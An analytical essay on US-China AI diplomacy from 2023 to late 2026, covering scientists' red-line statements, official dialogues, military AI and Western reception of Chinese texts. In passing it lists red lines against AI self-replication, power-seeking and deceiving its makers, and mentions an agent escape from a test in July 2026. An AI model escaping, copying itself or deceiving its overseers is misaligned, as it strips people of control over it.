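Chinese experts had helped to draw red lines for AI before DeepSeek's. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and listed five things that no AI system should do, such as copying itself without human approval. Meetings like this are the most direct way for an idea to pass between the two countries, but they are hard to study because most of what people say in them stays private.

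### The scientists' statements

The meeting in Beijing was one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, the best-known unofficial talks. The Safe AI Forum, a Western nonprofit, organises them, and the participants publish a joint statement after each meeting. Canadians and Europeans also take part, so the talks are not strictly between the United States and China.

| Meeting | Signatories include | Main requests |
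|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin | Registration of powerful models; red lines that trigger the shutdown of a system and all its copies; a third of AI research spending on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Yao | Five red lines: copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power, helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks, deceiving its makers or regulators |
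| Venice, September 2024 | Bengio, Gillian Hadfield, Yao | Plans between governments for AI emergencies; evidence of safety from developers; research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Hinton, Russell, Yao | Evidence of safety before release; red lines that countries can verify; research on AI that is safe by design |

The scientists' later requests are more practical. In Beijing they described what AI must never do, while in Venice and Shanghai they paid more attention to how one country could check on another. After the Venice meeting, Hadfield, a legal scholar, asked whom anyone would call if a model began to improve itself. Two years later the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. They may have got the idea elsewhere, since hotlines are common in diplomacy.

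Zhipu and the leading American laboratories are all working on AI that improves itself, which is already hard to reconcile with the first of the Beijing red lines. Zhipu could say that it respects the line because people review every risky change, but that review will be a weaker safeguard as its models do more of the work.

The Beijing statement may be one reason China's AI Safety Governance Framework, released six months later, includes self-replication and power-seeking, but the paper on extreme AI risks that Yao co-wrote is a more likely source.

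### Brookings and Tsinghua

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has held a dialogue on AI and national security with Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) since 2019. Fu Ying, the Tsinghua centre's founder, and John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings, wrote about the project in *Noema* magazine in 2020. They argued that their countries should work together to limit the dangers of military AI.

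Participants in the dialogue have also compiled a glossary of AI terms in English and Chinese. This is useful because words such as *anquan* (safety or security) are easy to misunderstand. If government texts began to use the glossary's definitions, that would be good evidence of the dialogue's influence, but so far the two governments have not agreed even on a name for AI.

Both centres have also suggested subjects for the official talks. Tsinghua CISS recommends organising them around the three risk categories of the Western-led International AI Safety Report: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and systemic risks. It considers misuse the most promising place to start, particularly cyberattacks and biological weapons.

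Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* similarly recommends starting with a few narrow risks that experts can treat as technical problems. It recommends leaving red lines and limits on releasing models until the two sides trust each other more, and keeping export controls out of the talks altogether. Years of meetings may have given the two centres a common agenda, but that does not mean either government has adopted it.

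### How many dialogues, and what they publish

In May 2024, Concordia AI counted eight Track 1.5 or Track II dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022, two of them about frontier safety. If each meeting counts separately, the scientists' meetings in Venice and Shanghai and an American-Chinese dialogue on the digital economy and AI had brought the total to at least 11 by October 2025. The true number is probably higher, since some groups never announce their meetings.

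The digital economy dialogue is unusual because its participants published what they had agreed. The National Committee on US-China Relations (NCUSCR, 2025) released a text in which both delegations called AI a core source of future economic competitiveness and agreed that it poses systemic risks no country can address alone. Trump and Xi met in South Korea on the last day of the dialogue. A year later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the new official dialogue on AI at an NCUSCR event in New York. The organisers have access to senior officials, but nothing in the reports of Bessent's speech can be traced to the 2025 text.

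Most unofficial talks publish less than this. Participants are usually allowed to repeat what they heard but not to reveal who said it. The rule helps people speak openly, but prevents historians from finding out who persuaded whom.

Organisers also prefer to invite people who think talking is worthwhile. A Chinese professor may need permission to attend and have to report to officials afterwards. This makes the meeting a better way to reach the Chinese government, but it also gives the professor a reason to speak carefully. The American participants are often former officials, and their successors may not want their advice.

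Nearly all the published claims about the value of these talks come from people who organise or attend them. In its introduction to a discussion among Track II participants, Tsinghua CISS suggests that keeping channels open "may itself become an important form of risk mitigation." By that standard, a meeting succeeds just by taking place. To judge the value of the talks, an outsider would need to know about meetings that failed, which organisers have little reason to publicise.

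### Official talks, 2024 to May 2026

Biden and Xi agreed to official talks on AI in November 2023, and their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint statement. *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation* (Xu and Yang, 2024) reported that both sides called the meeting "constructive". Their accounts otherwise had little in common. The Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry.

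Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains part of the difference. The American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, treated the talks as a way to manage a dangerous technology. Chinese officials seem to have regarded them more as a pillar of the US-China relationship, as climate talks had once been. A government that sees the talks this way can consider a meeting useful even if nobody there learns anything about AI.

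In August 2024, Foreign Minister Wang Yi and the American national security adviser Jake Sullivan held talks. The Chinese press release afterwards indicated that there would be a second round of the intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. The second round did not take place before Biden left office. His administration and Beijing reached only one further agreement on AI, a sentence about nuclear weapons in November 2024.

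Trump and Xi revived the talks in Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Guo Jiakun of China's foreign ministry said the leaders had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to a dialogue between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). He did not say which risks the dialogue would cover.

The same summit also produced shared wording. According to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the leaders agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". American arms controllers normally use "strategic stability" to mean that neither side has a reason to strike first with nuclear weapons. Xi uses it for the whole relationship, including trade and drug control. The phrase probably came from the Chinese side, because Beijing likes to give the relationship a fixed name. It tried to interest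 the Obama administration in a "new type of great-power relations", with little success.

### The "Super Intelligence" dialogue

American and Chinese trade teams held the first exchange on AI under Trump and Xi's agreement at their eighth round of economic consultations, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a commerce ministry spokesman, He Yadong, calling it the first dialogue on AI under the trade mechanism. By contrast, security officials and diplomats had led the American side in Geneva.

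Before meeting Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that this was China's position too, according to Lee. Xi proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to the Chinese account reported in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). The governments then announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

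ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions of the September agreement. The table compares them and adds each side's account of the next summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
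| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Human control, November | Humans must take part in military decisions | AI must always remain under human control |
| Joint work, November | "Joint guardrails", in Trump's words | More communication and coordination against AI security risks |

The American name for the dialogue is misleading because the Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence", and the dialogue is not especially about systems far more capable than people. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text does not use it. In November, Xinhua's English report used "super intelligence" for Trump's remarks and "artificial intelligence" for Xi's.

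Bessent gave the fullest description of the dialogue's purpose on 10 November, in the speech to the NCUSCR. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. Testing before release is close to what safety researchers on both sides have recommended, but exchanging practices does not oblige any company to adopt them.

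### Has the dialogue met?

There is no public evidence that the new dialogue had met by early December 2026. Both governments called the planned November session the "next" exchange, which implies they counted the September trade talks as the first. But those talks took place before the leaders announced the dialogue.

On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao did not say, and told them to ask the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn. Her answer suggests that the foreign ministry may not be in charge, which would fit the use of trade talks in September.

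The question was still open in late November. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) advertised a 23 November discussion of how the governments were moving forward with the dialogue and the incident channel. The next day, the Chinese magazine Caixin published *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("US-China AI dialogue: what to discuss next") (Abiri, 2026), with a caption that still gave November as the date of the next round. Officials could have met privately or treated conversations around the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange, but if so, neither government seems to have told the public.

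### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

The evidence for the November agreement on military AI comes from American accounts. The day after the summit, Bessent told CNBC, an American business channel, that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention this agreement. There, Xi asks the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", the phrase he had used since July.

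Bessent's wording varied, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", but in the same sentence he limited the ban on autonomy to "major military actions". Later he said only that nobody should launch a major military operation without human involvement. The first version could cover a drone's choice of target, while the last would let a commander approve an attack and leave every later choice to machines.

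Bessent may have taken Xi's general phrase about human control as a promise about weapons. Xi may also have said more in private than Xinhua reported. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) points out that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work.

There is even less evidence for "joint guardrails." The phrase comes from a remark by Trump, and neither Xinhua's account nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview includes it. On the day of the summit, Euronews ran the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump could reject global regulation and still want an arrangement with China, but he has not described any guardrail that the two countries would build together.

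### Human control of nuclear weapons, step by step

The two countries made their most specific promise about AI on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment, so it is much better documented than the one Bessent described.

Experts had discussed the subject for years, so dialogue organisers can plausibly claim some credit. The table traces the idea from those discussions to the leaders' statement.

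| Date | Step | What is documented, and what is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | Brookings and Tsinghua bring experts together on AI and national security | The meetings are documented. Any effect on Chinese nuclear policy is inferred |
| March 2021 | The National Security Commission on AI tells Washington to affirm that only humans can authorise nuclear use, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China | Documented in the commission's final report |
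| 2022 | The United States, Britain and France promise to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear use | The promise is documented. The commission's influence on it is inferred |
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi agree to official talks on AI | Documented. The *South China Morning Post* had predicted a pledge on AI and nuclear weapons, but none followed |
| May 2024 | Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly asks China and Russia to match the promise; the Geneva talks take place 12 days later | The request is documented. That the delegations discussed it in Geneva is inferred |
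| November 2024 | Biden and Xi affirm human control in Lima | Documented by both governments. Why Xi agreed is inferred |

On the documented record, a US commission recommended that Washington seek the promise, American diplomats publicly asked for it, and China later made it. This is good evidence that the wording came from the United States, but weak evidence that Track II dialogues played a part, because the request could have reached Beijing without any unofficial meeting.

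The missing evidence is from the Chinese side. A Chinese participant would need to say that he or she took the idea from a dialogue to an official, and a second source would need to confirm that the official acted on it. Chinese experts may well have passed the idea on. They could have assured their government that the American request was serious, or explained that it would not restrict other uses of AI. Either would have been a real contribution, even though the idea was already public.

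Xi also had his own reasons to agree. China says it will never use nuclear weapons first, and the Party has always insisted on commanding the armed forces itself. Its leaders seem unlikely to hand their most important military decision to software. They may have waited until Biden's last meeting with Xi to agree because they objected to matching a promise made by countries with larger or more advanced arsenals, or because they wanted to keep the concession until it could help the relationship.

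The promise covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, not the systems that detect an attack, assess it or recommend a response. A leader could have ten minutes to decide, rely only on an AI's account of what was happening, and still comply with the statement. Tsinghua CISS considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic and wants both sides to weigh AI's possible benefits as well. It recommends looking for red lines that both could accept, with retired officers and scholars continuing to work on them in Track II dialogues.

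The Lima statement looks closer to borrowing than to adoption, in the terms used for other Chinese texts. China accepted foreign wording, but no outsider knows of a weapon, budget or procedure that changed as a result. The statement could still matter, because a Chinese officer who wanted to automate part of the launch decision would now have to explain why this did not contradict Xi.

### What Chinese military writers want from AI

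Xi's promise in Lima covers only a small part of what the Chinese military hopes to do with AI. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) calls its goal "intelligentization" (智能化), which means using AI throughout the armed forces, from finding targets to planning operations. Lee notes that the term entered Chinese military discussion more than a decade ago and became a formal objective in the 2019 defence white paper. She finds little argument for restraint in the PLA's public doctrine.

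The reasoning behind it is mainly about speed. If AI lets one army understand a battle and respond in seconds, an enemy that waits for human approval will always be late. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), the American analyst Elsa Kania described PLA thinkers who expected combat to become too fast for the human mind. One of them, Chen Hanghui, thought people would eventually have to give machines most of the decisions. Many American officers worry about the same pressure. Giving machines most of the decisions is difficult to reconcile with a promise that humans will be involved in "any military decisions".

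In a 2018 paper to the United Nations, China supported limits on lethal autonomous weapons but defined them very narrowly. A weapon would have to be lethal, act without any human intervention during the whole task, be impossible to stop once started, kill regardless of conditions and targets, and learn in ways that exceeded human expectations. Few generals would want such a weapon, and banning it would leave the PLA free to develop almost everything its writers have proposed.

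Some Chinese military experts are more cautious. Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found writers who doubted that AI was reliable enough for combat or feared that it could escalate a crisis. Their main worry was often that the systems would not work. An officer with that worry might support better testing, which would make accidents less likely, but still use the weapon as soon as it passed.

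Published doctrine is also limited as evidence, because military writers gain attention by describing the future of war and seldom decide which systems the army buys or how much freedom commanders give them. Still, the scientists who attend dialogues on loss of control do not command the PLA, and its public writing shows little sign that their arguments have reached it. The narrowest version of the Shenzhen agreement, in which a human only has to approve a major operation, would easily fit Chinese doctrine. If Xi did agree to something on military AI in November, it was probably close to that.

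### The case that talks buy time or legitimacy

Critics of the dialogues in each country suspect the other country of using them to gain an advantage. American critics think Beijing offers talks to calm Washington and discourage new export controls while Chinese companies catch up. China can also suspend talks as a punishment. In July 2024 it halted nuclear arms control talks because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan.

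Chinese critics can find support for their suspicions in American arguments for dialogue. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the American embassy in Beijing. She said talks would let Washington see where China was going with AI, what had worked and what had failed. Without talks, she thought, Americans would be less able to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them. She was trying to persuade a sceptical American audience, but a Chinese official could reasonably read her remarks as a reason to say as little as possible.

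Both leaders also gain some legitimacy without having to slow any project. In September Trump could refuse new guardrails at home and still announce an agreement on AI risks. Roytburg (2026) puts this contrast in the headline of *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Xi could present China as the country asking for human control.

The charge about buying time is weaker than the one about legitimacy. Washington tightened its controls on remote access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen summit, so the prospect of talks did not stop it. Chinese companies also kept developing their models. The talks would be harmful if officials treated them as a substitute for testing or regulation, but there is no clear example of that yet.

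Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process" if neither country has agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise a response. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found in mid-November that public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

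A crisis channel also works only if both governments answer it. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, therefore recommends regular meetings with a narrow agenda, so that officials know each other before a crisis. The proposal draws on the two countries' military talks about safety at sea, which began in 1998 and have survived many disputes. Those talks have not prevented every accident; in 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, killing the Chinese pilot.

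Such a channel may matter more for AI than for ships, because it can be hard to tell an AI accident from an attack. Tsinghua CISS warns that governments that trust each other so little could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. If an American company's agents escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, and broke into a Chinese power company, Washington would want to tell Beijing quickly that nobody had ordered it. Beijing would have to decide whether to believe this, and the company might not yet know what its agents had done. The two governments have not said whether an escape that stayed inside the United States would also require a warning.

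## How Chinese texts and arguments are read in the West

American officials who received a Chinese warning about a runaway AI system would have to judge it partly by what they already believed about China. Few of them read Chinese. Those outside the intelligence agencies depend on a few small translation projects, reporters who use those projects, and English documents that Chinese institutions write for foreigners.

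### Who translates, and what they choose

Some of these projects publish more about their funding than others.

| Project | Texts it usually chooses | Home and known funding |
|---|---|---|
| DigiChina | Laws, plans and official speeches, often with comments from several experts | Began at the think tank New America in 2017; now at Stanford University |
| CSET | Documents on technology that matter to national security | Part of Georgetown University; began in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving |
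| ChinAI | Chinese essays and journalism about technology | Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University writes it; readers can pay if they wish |
| China Media Project | Party newspapers, slogans and changes in official wording | Began at the University of Hong Kong; now independent |
| Concordia AI | Safety research, safety policy and experts' statements | A consultancy in Beijing |
| ChinaTalk | Interviews, policy debates and material from Chinese companies | Jordan Schneider founded it; sells subscriptions |
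| David Cowhig | Whatever interests him, from Party discipline to philosophy | A retired American diplomat's personal blog |

All of these can be accurate and still give readers very different pictures of China. Concordia AI's readers learn about many Chinese people who worry about AI safety, because Concordia looks for them. CSET's readers learn more about China as a strategic rival. *China's Advanced AI Research*, an older CSET report, describes about 30 organisations working on general AI, brain-inspired AI and links between brains and computers. It concludes that "China views this research as moving toward general artificial intelligence". The researchers picked those organisations because they did such work, so the report is good evidence that the work exists, but not of how much it matters to China's leaders.

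CSET also has a direct route to Congress. In April 2026 it announced that Helen Toner, its interim director, had testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee about Chinese companies' distillation of American models, at a hearing titled "Stealth Stealing" (CSET, 2026).

Cowhig posts quickly, and he had posted the state security minister Chen Yixin's essay on AI risks by the day it appeared. He is also open about his opinions, calling talk of AI doomsday "monster movie-like" and a distraction. In late November he posted an item on Marxist philosophy and the limits of AI "intelligence". His September post on Chinese AI policy includes a long answer from ChatGPT above two official documents. He labels the answer clearly, but a hurried reader could still mistake it for a Chinese source and quote it.

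Machine translation is making Chinese texts much easier to get. In July 2026 *Qiushi* published a commentary called "Let technology always remain a human tool" under the name Wen Ping. The newsletter Sinocism issued an English version, translated by Anthropic's Claude and edited by a person, with the issue number, a link to the original and a note that Wen Ping was a pen name. Readers still need that kind of note to know how much weight to give the text.

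Some Chinese arguments are published in English. Tsinghua CISS's June 2026 English-language report on AI in China and the United States, for example, opens by urging the two "major AI powers" to work together. Its authors probably believe this, but they were writing for foreigners, so the report is weaker evidence of what Chinese experts tell each other than an article in a Chinese journal would be.

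### The reception of the *Qiushi* article

Qing Yuan's warning about human survival reached English readers within days and seems to have drawn little reaction. The fullest account of its reception is a 21 November post by jacquesthibs on the forum LessWrong.

According to the post, Matt Sheehan judged that no outlet of such authority had carried stronger language on existential risk. We can infer little about the author's rank from this, because his claim is about the journal and the wording. Sheehan follows these texts as closely as anyone in the West, but he has argued since 2024 that Chinese views on AI safety were changing quickly, and the article fits his argument.

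jacquesthibs warns that some may read the article as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy. Even that may give it too much weight. In the issue of *Qiushi* that Manoj reviewed, the editorial department had its own contribution, separate from Xi's speech and from the articles by named writers. Qing Yuan's piece belongs with the named writers, and nobody has explained publicly who he or she is.

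The other doubt is whether 智能爆发 means an "intelligence explosion" or only a "burst". The translation matters for claims that Beijing accepts the theory of self-improving AI, but it matters less for the warning as a whole, because the words about human survival mean the same thing either way.

jacquesthibs uses the article as one of several signs of how China thinks. He sets it beside Trump's remark about "joint guardrails" and beside the ambitions of Chinese laboratories. Zhipu, for instance, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". He concludes that Chinese companies are coming to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. The post is careful about the article's standing, but its title asks "What is China saying?", which is a lot to ask of one signed article. A supporter of a treaty could quote the warning from it, and an opponent could point out that it doesn't call for a slowdown.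 Both would be quoting accurately.

### "China won't slow down"

The argument that Thompson reported in September 2026 runs as follows:

1. The United States must slow AI development before someone builds a machine that nobody can control.
2. It cannot do so unless China slows down too.
3. China won't slow down.
4. Therefore the United States can't slow down.

The first step depends on technical forecasts, and the second depends on how a Chinese lead would harm America. The third is a prediction about Chinese decisions, so it requires evidence from China.

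Some people reach the same conclusion with a shorter argument. *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026) quotes the president saying that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen". He had dismissed the risks his critics raised, so he didn't need to know what China would do.

Other Western writers come up with the Chinese answer themselves. Rapley (2026) suggested in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, published the day before Xi's September visit to the White House, that Xi might tell Trump to do something about American AI if Americans were worried about it. This is plausible and resembles what some Chinese commentators had written, but it is a Western writer's guess.

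Chinese sources support at least four versions of the third step, and they lead to different conclusions.

| Reading of China | Evidence for it | What follows for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing would refuse any slowdown | The foreign ministry's "fearmongering" remark; the priority that plans give to development | The conclusion stands, if the second step is right |
| Beijing would refuse a deal that keeps China behind | Complaints about chip controls; Chinese experts who are sceptical but have not rejected the idea | Washington can't know until it makes a better offer |
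| Chinese laboratories follow American ones | Martin Chorzempa's account of the companies; distillation | Slowing down would slow China too, for a while |
| Beijing is not racing to superintelligence | The AI+ plan and its adoption targets | Slowing down would cost less than the second step assumes |

The third row deserves more attention than it gets. Chorzempa told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as "fast followers" who expect to build on American work on the hard problems of alignment and security. If he is right, a slower American frontier would leave them less to copy, and China would slow down somewhat without signing anything. The effect would end once the Chinese laboratories caught up, because they would then have to do the leading research themselves and might pull ahead. His account therefore supports a short American slowdown much better than a long one.

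A commentary in The Western Journal takes the fourth reading further. It argues that neither the White House nor the Politburo really believes in superintelligence, and compares the fear of a Chinese bid for it to the domino theory, the American belief that if Vietnam became communist, its neighbours would follow. The comparison is a useful warning against fighting plans that an opponent doesn't have. But the commentary infers the Politburo's beliefs from China's general posture, and the Politburo could change its mind faster than North Vietnam could have changed its aims.

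The second step also has problems. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the effect of safety rules on the race is "so small that even the sign is uncertain." This is a good reply to people who cite China to oppose any safety rule, but it doesn't apply to a slowdown of a year or two, which would use up some of America's lead.

The argument also has a logical problem. If its first step is true, its conclusion does not make it safe to carry on. The United States still has to choose between two dangers, and somebody has to compare them. The analysts in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* start from much the same rivalry but draw the opposite conclusion. They fear that the race could drive humanity "off a cliff", so they want the two countries to overcome their distrust.

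The second reading currently fits the Chinese evidence best, because the proposal Beijing rebuffed in September came from a company, not from Washington. Until Washington makes an offer, "China won't slow down" is a forecast, and whether it comes true depends partly on American policy.

### Three Chinese ideas in Western debate

The Chinese idea most often found in Western writing is that AI is a tool to spread through the economy. In September 2026, Sheehan told Thompson that Xi thinks AI will help a huge number of industries, citing the AI+ plan as an example. Earlier that year, on a podcast with Ross Douthat, *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, Kyle Chan contrasted this approach with the American focus on AGI. Both men were describing Chinese policy, so in their case the idea clearly came from China.

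Trump's advisers arrived at their version of "diffusion" separately. As Transformer explains, they mean exporting American hardware, software and standards as widely as possible, whereas Beijing mainly wants Chinese factories, hospitals and offices to use AI. The American Action Plan came out in July 2025, a month before China's AI+ plan, although China had taken the same approach to the internet in 2015. Ding had also made a scholarly case for diffusion in a 2024 book, using earlier industrial revolutions to argue that countries gain power by spreading new technologies widely. He is an expert on China, but most of his evidence came from the history of other countries.

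The idea that open models are a shared good travelled mainly from the West to China. American programmers had argued for shared code since the 1980s, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made a public case for open models in July 2024, before DeepSeek made Chinese ones famous. The Straits Times reported in September 2026 that Chinese developers promote open models partly because security teams can inspect them, modify them and use them for defence.

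China's own contribution is to connect open technology with development in poorer countries. China Media Project describes how the Party press printed Xi's July 2026 remarks above an article on closing the gap between countries, which presented China's advances in AI as advances for everyone. The American Action Plan also favours open models, but its aim is for American ones to become the world's standard. China's government could have the same aim for its own models while presenting them as a gift.

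"Human control" is the hardest phrase to trace. On 20 November 2026, the day after Xi used it in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions. Bessent had just heard the phrase, so this is the most likely case of Chinese wording shaping an American official's account. But the British campaign group Article 36 had called for "meaningful human control" of weapons in 2013, and American diplomats had asked China for a promise about nuclear weapons long before Xi's speech, so Bessent could have got the idea elsewhere.

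### Senator Sanders's panel

On the evening of 29 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont held a public discussion at the Capitol on the "existential threat" of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reports that it lasted about 75 minutes and was broadcast live. The speakers included the physicist Max Tegmark, the AI researcher David Krueger, and two Chinese experts, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. The Chinese experts joined online, although Domino Theory later described them as "on stage" with Sanders. Chinese accounts and the newsletter Pekingnology date the event to 30 April, probably because it was already morning in Beijing.

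Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) reports that Sanders called for collaboration with China, while most of Washington, in both parties, saw a race.

Criticism of the event began before anyone had spoken. Bessent wrote that Sanders was "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". Fox News noted that Xue chaired a committee backed by China's science ministry and that Zeng had ties to it. Stoll was the harshest, saying in *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade* that Sanders was working with people closely linked to the Communist Party. Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that receives money from Meta, said Chinese propaganda was aimed at persuading Americans to stop building data centres, and that politicians like Sanders were "walking right into it".

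Parts of this are true. Xue and Zeng advise the Chinese government, and neither could safely attack its AI policy at a foreign parliament. The Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Propaganda Outlets Jump Into Crusade Against Data Centers* reports that Chinese outlets had taken up the American campaign against data centres, and that Sanders backed a national moratorium on new ones. China would gain if the United States built fewer data centres. Xue's institute at Tsinghua, the Institute for AI International Governance, also used the event for publicity. It published *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) on 6 May and reused the opening a week later in *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). Both items call the discussion a "joint warning".

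The evidence against the charge is stronger. Zeng had made the same argument in *People's Daily* in January, including the case for slowing down. A propagandist who wanted only Americans to slow down would have had no reason to urge caution on Chinese readers. The Chinese speakers were also not the only people on the panel who were alarmed. According to Responsible Statecraft, Krueger thought the laboratories could develop superintelligence within five years. Xue complained that the international community, rather than the United States in particular, had been "not very effective" in dealing with AI's threats.

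The moratorium proposal also had an American source, the environmental group Food and Water Watch, according to the Free Beacon. Chinese outlets may have repeated American opposition to data centres because it suited them, but Sanders could have got the idea without hearing it from two Chinese professors.

Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) quotes Sanders's reply to Bessent and the investor Marc Andreessen. If Trump could sit down with Xi, Sanders said, American and Chinese scientists could sit down too. The week after the panel, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side. It is hard to see why contact with Chinese scientists would harm Congress if contact with Chinese officials would be useful to Bessent, even though he could reasonably say that negotiating with a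 foreign government differs from asking its advisers how to regulate AI at home.

The critics showed that the speakers had official ties and that Beijing could benefit from the publicity. To show that the panel was a propaganda operation, they would need evidence that Chinese officials had arranged the invitations or told the speakers what to say. The posts Xue and Zeng hold are a good reason to listen sceptically, especially when they praise Chinese policy, but are not evidence that their claims about AI were false.

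### Common misreadings

Western writers often treat one commentator's views as China's. In October 2026 ChinaTechNews published *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), about an essay by the scholar Jiang Yuhao. Jiang argued that AI had done little for productivity outside the technology industry, and that models still struggled with skills people cannot put into words. The article's first paragraph attributes his views to "Chinese technology analysts", in the plural. The article also presents his essay as a response to Trump's order renaming AI, issued a week earlier. A journal essay on productivity would be an odd way to respond to such an order so quickly, so the website may have made the connection itself.

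A second mistake is to quote a text without saying how authoritative it is, or to let a headline exaggerate its significance. Chen Yixin's September essay is a good example because many outlets covered it within two days. Rao kept to the risks Chen listed, but The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact on communist party rule* (2026) carried a subheading saying that AI could end Party rule. Chen had described threats he wanted the state to manage, and a minister who expected the Party to fall would not say so in a government magazine. Readers also needed to know that he was writing as head of the security ministry.

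Omissions are harder to interpret. Chen's essay doesn't mention human extinction, as Thorbecke noted in The Straits Times, and the AI+ plan doesn't mention AGI. How much an omission reveals depends on whether an author worried about the subject would have raised it in that kind of document.

Chen's omission of superintelligence is more informative than the one in the AI+ plan, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that an official does or does not fear superintelligence, and that an official who doesn't fear it would never mention it. An official who does might still leave it out of 90 per cent of industrial plans, because it doesn't belong there. Its absence from a plan then lowers the chance that the official is worried only from 50 per cent to about 47 per cent (0.45 ÷ 0.95). The worried official might leave it out of only 20 per cent of surveys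 of AI's dangers, so its absence from a survey would lower the chance from 50 per cent to about 17 per cent (0.1 ÷ 0.6).

Even then, the evidence is only about Chen and perhaps his ministry. AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which warns about loss of control, came out the day after his essay, so a reader would have been wrong to take the minister's silence on that risk for Beijing's opinion.
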